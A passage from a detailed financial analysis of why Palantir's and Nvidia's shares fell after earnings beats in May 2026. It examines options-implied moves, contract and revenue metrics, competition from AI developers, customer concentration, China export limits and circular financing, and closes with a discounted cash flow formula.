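| Average size of earlier moves after results | 13.5% | 3.6% to 7.6% |

The implied move for Nvidia comes from Reuters' *Nvidia shares set for $350 billion price swing after earnings, options show* (2026), published the day before Nvidia's earnings report. The implied move for Palantir comes from Barchart. CMC Markets (2026) gave almost the same figure for Palantir, 8.4%, while Horner (2026), in *Palantir Stock Shakes Off Big Tech Weakness Ahead of Earnings*, gave 11%. Both shares fell by less than any of these estimates.

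Nvidia's 1.8% fall was unusually small for a day after results. Reuters put the implied swing in its market value at about $355 billion in either direction, nearly four times the $95.9 billion it lost. If moves after results followed a bell curve with an average size of 6.5%, a move this small would occur about one time in six. The sources disagree about the average size of Nvidia's past moves, but even the lowest estimate, Newsquawk's 3.6% for recent quarters, is twice the May fall.

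Implied moves tend to be too large, partly because traders who sell options want payment for the risk. *Here's how Nvidia has traded each of the last 16 quarters* cites data from the options exchange Cboe in which the implied move exceeded the actual one in 14 of 20 quarters, with averages of 6.7% and 4.6%. Reducing May's implied move in the same proportion gives about 4.5%, still well over twice the actual fall. Nvidia looks somewhat worse compared with its industry, because an index of semiconductor shares rose 1.3% on 21 May, but its shortfall of about 3.1 percentage points against that index is also below 4.5%.

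Palantir's 8.35% needs a different correction because Barchart took it from options that expired on 8 May, so it covered four ordinary trading days as well as the day after the report. Moves on separate days partly cancel out, so the calculation uses their squares. If an ordinary day brings a move of 2.5%, the part due to the report is √(8.35² − 4 × 2.5²), or about 6.7%. Palantir's shares fell 6.9%, almost exactly the move that option prices implied. The fall was also smaller than seven of the eight moves that followed Palantir's previous reports. On the same bell-curve assumption, a fall at least this deep would follow about one report in five.

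Neither fall was unusual in size, so it is harder to treat either as a signal about the whole AI market. But even a fall of ordinary size has a cause, and a straddle's price doesn't indicate which way the shares will move.

The balance between calls and puts is a better guide to the direction traders expected, and it differed between the two companies. Before Nvidia's report, Reuters found demand shifting towards calls, which pay off when a share rises. One trader had bought a position that would return more than seven times its cost if Nvidia rose about 16% to $260 by 1 June. Bets on rising technology shares had gone from a five-year low in March to a five-year high in May. Buyers with such high hopes are easily disappointed, which supports the view that good news was already in Nvidia's price.

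For Palantir, by contrast, CMC Markets reported that puts outweighed calls. It reasoned that the shares could rise as traders closed their protective positions, unless the results were much worse than expected. The results were better than expected, but the shares fell. Owners with large gains may buy puts as insurance, so the puts do not prove that investors were pessimistic about the results. But together with the shares' 17.8% decline since January, they make it harder to argue that optimism before the report had already priced in the good news.

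### How shares usually respond to a beat

Shares often fall after a company beats forecasts. Bruce Johnson and Rong Zhao found in *Contrarian Share Price Reactions to Earnings Surprises* (2012) that shares moved in the opposite direction to the surprise in about 40% of cases. On 21 May, the tractor maker Deere fell 5.2% after beating forecasts and keeping its guidance for the year unchanged, while the clothing company Ralph Lauren also beat forecasts and rose 13.8%.

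On average, however, investors reward companies for beating forecasts. Eli Bartov, Dan Givoly and Carla Hayn studied American quarterly results from 1983 to 1997 in *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (2002). Among companies whose profits were equally good relative to forecasts made early in the quarter, those that met or beat the final forecast returned almost 3% more over the quarter than those that missed it. Managers can talk down the final forecast shortly before the results and then beat it. Bartov, Givoly and Hayn found that investors still rewarded beats that looked engineered this way, but by less.

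That finding is some evidence against a strict version of the priced-in view. If investors fully accounted for companies' habit of beating forecasts, a company would gain nothing by nudging the final forecast down and then beating it. But the 3% is the difference between beating and missing, and much of it may be a penalty for missing. In the example of the $225 share, a beat raised the price by 0.3%, while a miss lowered it by 11%.

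Growth shares are expensive relative to a company's accounting value because investors expect the company to expand. In *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns* (2002), Douglas Skinner and Richard Sloan found that between 1984 and 1996 these shares fell much further than others after bad surprises, but had no matching advantage after good ones. These sharp falls accounted for growth shares' lower long-run returns compared with cheaper shares.

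Palantir, which traded at 67 times sales, is an extreme example of a growth share, and a small disappointment could plausibly have caused its 6.9% fall. But Skinner and Sloan counted a surprise as bad when profit was below analysts' forecasts, and Palantir's was well above them. Their result helps explain the fall only if investors' true expectations were higher than both the consensus and the reported whisper, or if something other than profit disappointed them.

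### An explanation that can fit any move

The main objection to the priced-in view is that it can explain any price move. Nobody can observe what investors truly expected, so when results beat forecasts, a commentator can say investors had expected even better results if the share fell, or worse ones if it rose.

Someone explaining the fall in Nvidia's shares on 21 May could pick whichever one fitted from the forecasts made before 20 May. Before the report, Bihani listed what strong figures would look like: revenue above $80 billion, data-centre revenue above $73 billion and guidance above $88 billion. Nvidia passed all three, so its shares should have risen by this standard. UBS's standard was guidance of $90 billion to $91 billion, by which the shares should barely have moved. The most optimistic analyst had forecast $96 billion, and by that standard they should have fallen.

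Testing this view requires choosing which figure counts and recording the expectation for it before the results, then following many reports, including those after which the shares rose. If whisper numbers capture true expectations, shares should on average rise when a company beats its whisper number and fall when it beats the consensus but misses the whisper number. Whisper numbers should also predict the direction better than the consensus does. Two reports in one month are too few to settle this, and neither supports the prediction, because Palantir and Nvidia both beat the whisper numbers in the table and their shares still fell.

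Some people held a looser version of this view before the shares fell. Ahead of Nvidia's February results, the financial news site Benzinga asked viewers of its show what would happen. Finviz (2026) reported that 53% chose "Beat, but already priced in" and 30% expected a massive beat and new highs. Viewers who volunteer an answer are a poor sample of investors.

The view also implies that share-price reactions should shrink as a company's results become easier to predict, and there is some evidence of this for Nvidia. Matthews reports in *Nvidia shares set for $280 billion price swing after earnings, options show* that in August 2026 options implied a move of 5.4% after the company's next report, down from 6.5% in May. Chris Murphy of the trading firm Susquehanna said in the same article that the days of huge beats and moves of 10%, 15% or 20% were "kind of over". Nvidia's 1.8% fall was the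 sort of small reaction one would expect when strong reports have become routine.

Palantir's shares fell four times as much as Nvidia's, although its profit had exceeded even the whisper number. This view can explain that fall only if investors had expected a better result on some other measure. One candidate is revenue from American businesses, which at $595 million was below even the published consensus.

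## The view that Palantir's report showed growth about to slow

Several commentators blamed Palantir's fall on its revenue from American businesses. They argued that investors sold despite record totals because less prominent figures suggested that growth would soon slow. Morningstar, in *After earnings, is Palantir a buy, a sell, or fairly valued?*, suspected that the shares fell because this revenue slightly missed expectations. The broker XTB thought the miss mattered because rivals were gaining ground. AllMind AI's *Palantir Had Another Powerhouse Quarter. Its Stock Slid Anyway*, a digest of press coverage, also cited Palantir's high valuation and competition from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

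Palantir reports its sales to businesses as commercial revenue. Quartz wrote that people had long treated the commercial side as "nice if it happens", and that investors were waiting to see whether it could keep compounding.

### The figures that slowed

The table shows the disputed figures for four quarters. They come from Palantir (2026) and the company's earlier quarterly releases, except those for the third quarter of 2025, which come from Investing.com's *Palantir Q3 2025 slides*. Total contract value is the value of the contracts Palantir closed in the quarter, and remaining deal value is the value left on all its contracts at the end of the quarter. Growth rates are year over year.

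| | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial revenue | $306 million | $397 million | $507 million | $595 million |
| Growth | 93% | 121% | 137% | 133% |
| Total contract value, all customers | $2.27 billion | $2.8 billion | $4.26 billion | $2.41 billion |
| Growth | 140% | 151% | 138% | 61% |
| US commercial remaining deal value | $2.79 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.38 billion | $4.92 billion |
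| Growth | 145% | 199% | 145% | 112% |

Year-over-year growth in US commercial revenue slipped by only four percentage points, from 137% to 133%. Analysts had expected revenue of $605 million, which would have kept growth at 137%. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell more, from 28% to 18%, because revenue rose by $88 million in the first quarter of 2026 after rising by $110 million in the last quarter of 2025.

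Palantir's total revenue growth still rose from 70% to 85%, because sales to other customers grew faster than before. Growth in US government revenue rose from 66% to 84%, and growth outside the United States rose from about 23% to about 37%. An investor who valued Palantir mainly for its sales to American businesses could therefore see the record total as slightly bad news.

Contract growth slowed much more than revenue growth did. In the US commercial business, remaining deal value grew 78 percentage points faster than revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 8 points faster in the fourth, but 21 points slower in the first quarter of 2026. Contracts come before revenue, so this is the best evidence in the report that growth was about to slow.

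### How a contract becomes revenue

Suppose a customer signs a five-year contract at $20 million a year. Palantir adds the full $100 million to total contract value that quarter, before it has earned any of it. It records revenue as it provides the service, so after the first year it has recorded $20 million of revenue, and $80 million is left in remaining deal value.

Total contract value depends as much on a contract's length as on its yearly price. If the same customer had signed for two years, Palantir would have recorded $40 million of contract value and the same first-year revenue. Total contract value can therefore fall when customers choose shorter contracts, even if none of them spends less per year.

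Both measures also include money that customers have not firmly promised. Palantir calculates them by assuming that customers will use every option to extend and that none will cancel, but it warns that customers can terminate most of its contracts. Many of these allow termination "for convenience", meaning the customer can leave without showing that Palantir did anything wrong. American government agencies normally keep this right, and they depend on Congress to fund later years.

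A stricter measure, remaining performance obligations, covers only contracted revenue that the customer cannot cancel and Palantir has not yet recorded. Palantir also leaves out contracts with an original term of twelve months or less. If a government agency signed the $100 million contract but committed to only one year, with options on four more, at most $20 million would count at signing. If the agency could cancel the first year too, the figure could be close to zero. A large government award can therefore add a lot to total contract value but almost nothing to remaining performance obligations, even if the agency eventually pays for all five years.

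Palantir's figures for its US commercial business nearly add up. The business began 2026 with $4.38 billion of remaining deal value, closed $1.18 billion of new contracts and recorded $0.60 billion of revenue. That should leave $4.96 billion, and Palantir reported $4.92 billion. Cancellations or changes to contracts could explain the difference. Palantir also sometimes removes contracts from the total when it doubts a customer's ability to pay.

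Remaining deal value grew more slowly because new US commercial contracts fell from $1.34 billion in the previous quarter to $1.18 billion, while Palantir recorded more revenue from existing contracts. Recording that revenue reduces the value remaining. But Palantir still signed about twice as much US commercial business as it recorded in revenue, so the total kept growing.

### How revenue can speed up while contracts slow down

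A hypothetical company shows how revenue growth can rise after growth in new contracts has begun to fall. All its contracts last two years, start in the January after signing and bring in half their value each year. It signed $100 million of contracts in each of years 1 and 2. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Year | New contracts | Growth | Revenue | Growth | Left to run at year end | Growth |
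|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 100% | 100 | | 250 | |
| 4 | 300 | 50% | 150 | 50% | 400 | 60% |
| 5 | 360 | 20% | 250 | 67% | 510 | 28% |

Revenue in year 5 is half of the $200 million in contracts signed in year 3 plus half of the $300 million signed in year 4, or $250 million. Revenue growth rises from 50% to 67%, while growth in new contracts falls from 50% to 20%. Year 6 revenue comes from the contracts signed in years 4 and 5, so it is $330 million whatever the company signs in year 6. Revenue growth drops to 32%, which could have been predicted from the contracts.

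The forecast is less certain for Palantir than for this company because Palantir's contracts vary in length and customers often expand them. *Palantir Q1 FY 2026 Revenue Beats Estimates, US Demand Drives Outlook Raise* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports net dollar retention of 150%, meaning that existing customers spent about one and a half times as much as a year earlier. If customers keep expanding at that rate, future revenue will be higher than a forecast based on today's contracts.

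Palantir's own guidance also implies slower growth. Its second-quarter forecast implies growth of 79%, and its full-year forecast implies about 63% for the second half. The company forecast that US commercial revenue would grow at least 120% in 2026, which requires only 117% growth in the remaining three quarters. However, Palantir's guidance has been cautious. It had forecast first-quarter revenue of $1.532 billion to $1.536 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Did Anthropic Suck the Air From Palantir’s Commercial Contract Tailwinds?* (2026), and actual revenue was 6% higher. If Palantir beat its second-quarter forecast by the same margin, growth would accelerate again, to about 91%.

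### How uneven the contract totals are

Growth in total contract value fell from 138% to 61%. The size of that drop, which looks like the clearest sign of trouble, depends heavily on when a few large contracts closed. If customers had signed $500 million of the fourth quarter's contracts a few weeks later, in January, growth would have been about 110% in the fourth quarter and 94% in the first. Palantir lists seasonality and a long, unpredictable sales cycle among its risks.

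The fourth quarter was also unusual. Its total beat the previous record by more than $1.5 billion, according to MarketBeat. MarketBeat's figures imply that commercial customers outside the United States signed about $1.3 billion of contracts, up from about $0.1 billion in the third quarter. One or two very large contracts could explain that jump, and contracts that large are unlikely to come every quarter.

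About nine tenths of the drop in total contract value from the fourth quarter to the first came from outside the US commercial business. Palantir closed 206 deals of at least $1 million in the first quarter, up from 180 in the fourth, but deals of at least $10 million fell from 61 to 47. Over the year to March 2026, however, Palantir closed about $11.7 billion of contracts, roughly 120% more than in the year before, so contract value was still growing faster than revenue.

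These adjustments make the slowdown look less sudden, but growth still slowed. Without the jump in foreign commercial contracts, total contract value would have grown by about 75% in the fourth quarter, already about half the third quarter's 151%. Palantir had reported 222% growth in the value of new US commercial contracts for the second quarter of 2025, but that growth fell to 67% in the fourth quarter and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. Most of that decline was public before the May report, so it should already have affected the share price.

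Remaining deal value is steadier because it adds up contracts from many quarters. But the growth rates of 199%, 145% and 112% start from a peak. Growth had also been 145% in the second quarter of 2025, so the first drop only returned it to its earlier rate by the end of the year. The fall to 112% was new information in May, and it is harder to explain by the timing of a few contracts.

### Competition from Anthropic and OpenAI

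A slowdown worries investors more if they think competitors are causing it. The core of Palantir's software is the ontology, a layer that links records to the things they describe, such as machines, orders and patients, and controls who may see or change those records. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform lets AI models, including other companies' models, work through the ontology.

Anthropic and OpenAI develop such models and also sell agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks in a customer's own systems. If an agent can navigate a company's records without Palantir's software, the company could buy from the developer directly. Oninvest's *Palantir posted its fastest revenue growth rate in 6 years* reports that analysts at the bank HSBC believed the two developers' agents were catching up with Palantir in its part of the software market.

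The developers have also copied Palantir's way of selling. Palantir sends its own engineers to work inside a customer's organisation, so the software becomes useful sooner. Morningstar points to OpenAI's DeployCo as an attempt to do the same. This weakens one possible defence of Palantir, that a good model is of little use to a company that doesn't know how to fit it into its work.

This worry was published before the results, whereas many explanations of share-price moves appear only afterwards. On 4 May 24/7 Wall St. wrote that Anthropic's sales of its Claude models to large companies had made buyers reconsider their software. Investors called the resulting fall in software shares the "SaaS-pocalypse", after "software as a service", or software that customers rent. 24/7 Wall St. asked whether Palantir's commercial sales had kept growing through this shock, so the US commercial figure was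 already a test of competition when Palantir published it.

Palantir did well on that test by most standards. It had 615 US commercial customers, 42% more than a year earlier, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports, and revenue per customer was up about 64%. If rivals were already taking its business, existing customers would probably not be spending so much more. But customer growth had slowed from 65% two quarters earlier. Customers on multi-year contracts may also wait until renewal to switch, so losses to competitors could appear late.

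### Why Palantir might keep its customers

Palantir's management argues that better models make its software more necessary, because a company that lets agents change orders or move money has to know who authorised each action, what it cost and whether the result is reliable. Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, accepts much of this argument. He thinks Palantir competes less with model developers than with Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, which also want to manage agents inside large companies. If he is right, the threat from Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than investors feared, but Palantir still has strong competitors.

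Morningstar judged it "possible, but not probable" that the leading models threaten the ontology, citing Palantir's controls and a technical constraint. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and using much of it is expensive. A large company has far more records than will fit, so something has to select the relevant ones. This protection could shrink as models improve and become cheaper to run.

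Palantir's management expects the falling cost of running models to lead companies to use more agents, which would then need Palantir's controls. In the bearish case that Morningstar sets out, cheaper and more capable agents make it easier for others to build what Palantir sells. Both could happen at once, so the market could grow while Palantir's market share and prices fall. One quarter of rapid growth cannot show which effect will be stronger.

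After the report, Morningstar raised its estimate of Palantir's average yearly growth over the next five years from 42% to 45%, which would make revenue about 11% higher by then than it had previously forecast. It also cut its estimate of yearly growth after the tenth year from 15% to 12%, because of competition from AI developers. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so Morningstar kept its fair value estimate at $153 a share, above the price both before and after the fall.

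### Too few customers or too few engineers?

Palantir could also attribute any slowdown to limited capacity rather than weak demand. Its management said American demand exceeded what the company could deliver, and Hinchcliffe considers delivery capacity the main open question. In his letter to shareholders, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, praised the company's restraint in hiring. Annualised revenue per employee had reached $1.5 million, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir's US commercial, government deals surge in Q1* (2026). Because Palantir sends engineers to its customers but hires few new engineers, some customers may well have to wait.

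If customers were signing contracts faster than Palantir could carry them out, unfinished work should have grown relative to revenue. In the US commercial business, remaining deal value instead fell from 9.1 quarters of revenue in the middle of 2025 to 8.3 quarters by March 2026. Palantir may have been turning customers away before they signed, which would not show up in these figures. In that case, a shortage of engineers would still limit growth, but hiring could fix that more easily than it could fix a loss of customers to OpenAI.

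### How much of the 6.9% this explains

The missing revenue is far too small to account for the fall by itself. US commercial revenue fell short by $10 million, or $40 million over a year. Even at Palantir's high price of 67 times sales, that is worth about $2.7 billion, a ninth of the $24.3 billion drop in its market value. By the same crude calculation, Palantir's 2026 guidance, which was $386 million above analysts' forecasts, would have added about $26 billion. Morningstar also says that reclassifying customers can explain the miss. Moving a customer to another category lowers US commercial revenue without changing Palantir's total.

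The figures better explain the fall if investors used them to revise their forecasts for many years ahead. A company that grows by 30% a year for ten years ends up 13.8 times its original size, while one that grows by 29% ends up 12.8 times its original size, or about 7% smaller. If a share's value depends mostly on the company's size a decade from now, losing one percentage point of yearly growth is enough to cause a fall like Palantir's. Growth in remaining deal value slowed from 145% to 112%, which could easily have changed a forecast by that much. But so could many other things, such as a conversation with a customer or a new product from Anthropic, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of its cause.

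The timing fits this view only loosely. Palantir published the revenue and contract figures together at 4:05 pm on 4 May, almost an hour before its call with investors. In late trading the shares first rose just over 1% and then fell more than 2%, according to Oninvest. The first buyers may have reacted to the headline results and later sellers to the details. Yet most of the fall came the next day, when the figures were already public. Large investors may have needed the night to work through them or waited for the regular session, when it is easier to sell many shares.

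Unlike the argument that good results were already in the price, this view is based on figures that did get worse. The slowdown in remaining deal value and the worry about competition probably contributed to Palantir's fall. The total contract value figure is weaker evidence because the quarter before it was unusual. None of these figures can explain why Nvidia's shares fell 16 days later.

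## The view that Nvidia's results left its main risks open

Nvidia's results showed no slowdown like the one in Palantir's contracts. Sales and guidance both rose, so people who looked for a cause within the company pointed to risks that the results left open. *NVDA Stock Slips After Hours* (Nayar, 2026) reports that Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, doubted that one more better-than-expected quarter could convince investors that "the AI build-out has durability into 2027 and 2028". Nvidia's market value of $5.4 trillion depends on how much customers will buy over many years, and revenue from February to April could not establish that.

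Investors worried mainly about the loss of the Chinese market, customers that design their own chips, Nvidia's dependence on a few buyers, and its investments in companies that use its products.

### China

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. Washington then began to require a licence to export the H20, and Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. A year later, customers headquartered in China accounted for 6% of Nvidia's revenue, down from 22%.

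Hopes of a recovery rose in the week before the May results. CommBank's *Wall Street hits fresh highs after Beijing talks* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, travelled to Beijing with President Trump, and that the shares gained 4.4% on 14 May after the US cleared sales of the more powerful H200 to Chinese companies. Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion, so the rise added over $200 billion to its value, about twice what it lost on 21 May.

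American permission was not enough for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips in China. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the results that Beijing was resisting the sales because it wanted to build up Chinese suppliers. Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its quarterly filing that Washington had been licensing small amounts of the H200 since February, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Each chip would also have to enter the United States for inspection and incur a 25% tariff, which Nvidia might be unable to pass on to the buyer.

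Nvidia therefore assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its guidance, and Nayar linked the shares' slip in late trading to that assumption. The missing revenue is modest by Nvidia's standards. Another $4.6 billion a quarter would have raised the $91.0 billion outlook by 5%, to $95.6 billion, close to the most optimistic forecasts. The long-term loss could be larger. Developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips write software for its competitors' chips, which can help those competitors win customers outside China.

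But the assumption was not new. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that it was "consistent with last quarter", according to the transcript in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), so it could disappoint only investors who had hoped for a change after 14 May. If they had seen a 30% chance that guidance would include Chinese sales worth 5% of the share price, learning that it did not would have lowered the price by at most 1.5%, which is nearly all of Nvidia's fall. The true effect was probably smaller, because the sales could still come later.

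### Customers that design their own chips

Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips and also design their own. A company that knows which tasks its chips will run can leave out features that Nvidia has to include for its wider range of customers. Nvidia lists such designs among its risks. Briefs' *Nvidia's Record Quarter Came With A Warning About Its Customers* (2026) presented this as a warning about Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but Nvidia names no company where it lists this risk.

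Nvidia's high prices give customers a reason to try designing their own chips. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 75%, so every $100 of products it sells costs about $25 to supply. A large customer may save money even if its own chip is somewhat worse. It can also use the chip to bargain for a discount, which would hurt Nvidia more than losing the same percentage of its sales. On the latest quarter's figures, a 10% price cut would take $8.2 billion off operating profit of $53.5 billion. Selling 10% fewer products would take off about $6.1 billion, because Nvidia wouldn't have to pay to make the unsold products.

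Huang replied that Nvidia was gaining market share. He said its business with Anthropic had been "largely zero until just recently" and that Nvidia was now helping Anthropic secure far more computing capacity. Amazon and Google were still buying Nvidia's chips even though they had their own. Amazon planned to add more than a million, and Google would offer its cloud customers clusters of up to 960,000.

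Nvidia's sales figures partly support this reply. Its revenue from hyperscalers rose 115% from a year earlier. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research said on the call that analysts expected hyperscalers' total capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, to grow by 90% to 100% in 2026. The two periods do not match exactly, but hyperscalers were clearly not abandoning Nvidia. Even so, investors were eager to back alternatives. On 14 May, the day of the H200 news, shares in the rival chipmaker Cerebras rose 68% in their market debut.

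### A few very large buyers

Nvidia introduced a new breakdown of its data-centre revenue on 20 May, in the finance chief's commentary published with the results (Nvidia, 2026). The hyperscale category covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The other covers smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, along with industrial firms, other businesses and governments.

| Quarter ending | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
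|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale revenue | $17.6 billion | $33.8 billion | $37.9 billion |
| Other data-centre revenue | $21.5 billion | $28.5 billion | $37.4 billion |
| Hyperscale share | 45% | 54% | 50% |

Nvidia presented the split between hyperscale and other revenue as evidence of a diverse customer base. Revenue outside hyperscale grew 31% in a single quarter, compared with 12% for hyperscale, and Huang said it came from hundreds or thousands of companies, most of which would never design a chip.

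The two categories are partly linked, because hyperscalers and specialised AI clouds rent computers to some of the same AI developers. Anthropic, for example, is expanding through two hyperscalers, Amazon and Microsoft, and through CoreWeave, a specialised AI cloud. If a developer of that size cut its spending, both categories could shrink. Nvidia also estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue by renting Nvidia's chips from cloud companies.

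The filing shows more concentration than the new split does. Three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of total revenue, or about $44 billion combined. In the same quarter a year earlier, Nvidia listed two, at 16% and 14%. The three may not be hyperscalers, because many direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for other companies. But Nvidia says some of the companies that buy through direct customers also represent 10% or more of its revenue.

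If the largest direct customer halved its orders, Nvidia would lose about $8.6 billion of revenue a quarter and could be left with products it had already ordered from suppliers. At the end of April it had $25.8 billion of inventory and $119 billion of commitments for manufacturing, supply and capacity, only some of which it could cancel or change. Nvidia recently took a charge on its H20 chips after expected sales disappeared.

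Nvidia's customers have made far fewer long-term commitments in return. The company's remaining performance obligations, the stricter measure of contracted revenue described for Palantir, were $2.6 billion for contracts longer than a year. Sales in 2028 therefore depend mostly on decisions customers have yet to make. The figure excludes shorter orders, so it is not a sign of weak demand.

### Investments in companies that use Nvidia's chips

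Nvidia spent $18.6 billion in the quarter on non-marketable securities, mainly stakes in private companies, up from $0.6 billion a year earlier. That was more than the $17.5 billion that Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports for the whole previous fiscal year. Some of the money went to AI developers that may use Nvidia's chips through cloud companies. Nvidia expected to invest another $27 billion by January 2027.

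Critics call such investments circular financing, like the deals the IMF reviewed. Suppose Nvidia pays $1 billion for a stake in a cloud company, which spends all the money on Nvidia's systems. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia records $750 million of gross profit. It records the stake as an asset, so buying it does not reduce profit. But Nvidia's cash has fallen by $250 million, the cost of supplying the systems.

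If the cloud company does well, Nvidia has in effect paid $250 million for a stake worth $1 billion or more. If the company fails, Nvidia writes off the stake and loses a customer. It ends up $250 million worse off, after earlier reporting a large profit. Investors who took the sale as a sign of independent demand would have overestimated Nvidia's future revenue.

Nvidia owns about 10% of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out, according to *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026). In April, Nvidia was also guaranteeing up to $3.5 billion of its partners' lease payments and had committed $30 billion to renting cloud capacity, mainly for its own research. The guarantees may since have become much larger. In July, *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (The News International, 2026) described a reported $250 billion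 guarantee that would let OpenAI lease a data centre. An earlier plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI was only a letter of intent, which Huang later called "never a commitment".

Huang answered the charge after Nvidia's results in November 2025. He argued that investing in OpenAI supported a deep technical partnership and gave Nvidia a share of a valuable company, and he expected "extraordinary returns" (quoted in Jander, *NVIDIA Slams AI Bubble Talk, Market Talks Back*). Kress added in May 2026 that Nvidia invested in its suppliers as well as in companies that help sell its products.

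The quarter's accounts supported Huang, at least on paper. Nvidia's holdings produced the $15.9 billion gain that made its GAAP profit higher than its adjusted profit. But $13.4 billion of that was unrealised gains on listed shares, and Nvidia could not yet freely sell most of its listed holdings. Including purchases, the value of its stakes in other companies rose from about $40 billion to $82 billion in three months.

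Even so, circular financing cannot explain most of Nvidia's sales. If all of the $18.6 billion Nvidia invested had returned as revenue within the quarter, more than 75% of its revenue would still have come from elsewhere. The true share was almost certainly higher, since some of the investment went to suppliers and AI developers have many other costs. Nvidia's backing may also help customers borrow from others, which this calculation leaves out. Nvidia's $82 billion in stakes equals about 1.5% of its market value, so investors have more to fear from losing orders than from losing the stakes.

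### Nvidia's case that demand will last

Management forecast $1 trillion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin, its current and next generations of chips, from 2025 through 2027. Huang expected demand for Rubin systems to exceed supply for as long as Nvidia sold them. Executives have an interest in sounding confident, but outsiders can check Kress's evidence that the price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, had risen 20% since January. If cloud companies had built too much capacity, rents for older chips should have been falling.

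Nvidia's cash flow shows that its customers were paying their bills. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment, was $48.6 billion in the quarter. The timing of payments raised that figure. Nvidia paid no federal income tax in the quarter, and the tax it owed rose by $8 billion. Customers also paid about six days faster than in the previous quarter, which added roughly $5 billion. Adjusting for both leaves about $35 billion. The standard definition also excludes purchases of stakes in other companies, and the $18.6 billion of private investments would have used more than half of that $35 billion.

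The board authorised another $80 billion of share buybacks, on top of $38.5 billion still available. Together these equalled about 2% of Nvidia's market value. The board also raised the quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share, which costs about $6 billion a quarter. Nvidia does not have to buy the full amount and can suspend the programme at any time, but it returned about $26 billion through buybacks and dividends in the following quarter (Nvidia, 2026). These payments suggest that management was not worried about running short of cash, but investors can learn little from them about what customers will order in 2028.

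Hyperscalers' spending plans are better evidence on that question, though Nvidia's executives described them inconsistently. Kress cited forecasts of more than $1 trillion in 2027, while Huang spoke of $1 trillion in 2026, well above the $725 billion that King reported. Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* gives 2026 plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These plans total up to $740 billion, so the hyperscalers had not cut back since May.

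Paying for these plans has become harder. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. They were spending more than their businesses brought in, so further growth in their orders may depend on lenders and investors. In February, Fortune (2026) cited a report by the rating agency Moody's that found $662 billion of future data-centre leases not yet on big technology companies' balance sheets. These leases make it harder to stop building suddenly, but they do not require anyone to fill the buildings with Nvidia's chips.

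### What investors learned on 20 May

Most of these risks were already known. Fortune (2025) had reported in August 2025 that two customers made up 39% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reported that the two largest customers made up 36% of full-year revenue. Circular financing had already worried investors in November 2025, when Nvidia's shares rose after strong results but were down by noon the next day. Jander attributed the fall to unease about Nvidia's deals with OpenAI.

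Known risks, like expected good news, should already be in the price. The view therefore better explains why Nvidia's shares didn't rise after strong results than why they fell. For the shares to fall, investors had to think the risks had grown or be disappointed that they had not shrunk. A small change in their estimate of the risks would have been enough. If a collapse in orders would halve Nvidia's value, raising their estimate of its probability from 10% to 13.5% would lower the share price by about 1.8%.

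The filing gave investors some reason to worry more. Three customers now provided 54% of revenue, and Nvidia had put more into private companies in one quarter than in the whole previous year. Both risks would become serious if AI spending fell. But a general fear of lower AI spending should have hurt other chipmakers' shares too, and the index of semiconductor shares rose 1.3% on 21 May.

Fear of competition fits that day's share prices better, since Nvidia fell while other chipmakers and Amazon rose. Nvidia published no figures on its rivals' sales, so its results contained little direct evidence of lost business. The 12% quarterly growth in revenue from hyperscalers, the customers best able to design their own chips, was the new figure most likely to have added to this fear.

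## How much growth did the share prices require?

The explanations so far differ on whether the prices before the falls required more growth than Palantir and Nvidia could deliver. If they did, a lower price was overdue and the falls may have been a first step towards it; otherwise, the falls were small corrections to defensible prices. Anyone can estimate the growth a share price requires by working backwards from the price, using a few assumptions about returns and profit margins.

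### From growth to a price

Investors value a share by adding up the cash they expect the company to produce for its owners, discounted to what it is worth today. Suppose a company will produce $4 of cash per share next year and 4% more every year after that, and investors require a return of 8% a year. The first $4 is worth $3.70 today (4 ÷ 1.08). The second year's $4.16 is worth $3.57 (4.16 ÷ 1.08²), and later amounts keep shrinking. Added up for ever they come to $100, which the constant-growth formula gives directly:

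value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Here the price is $4 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or $100. Someone who pays $100 gets 4% a year in cash and another 4% from growth in the share's value, which add up to the required 8%. More than two thirds of the $100 comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year.

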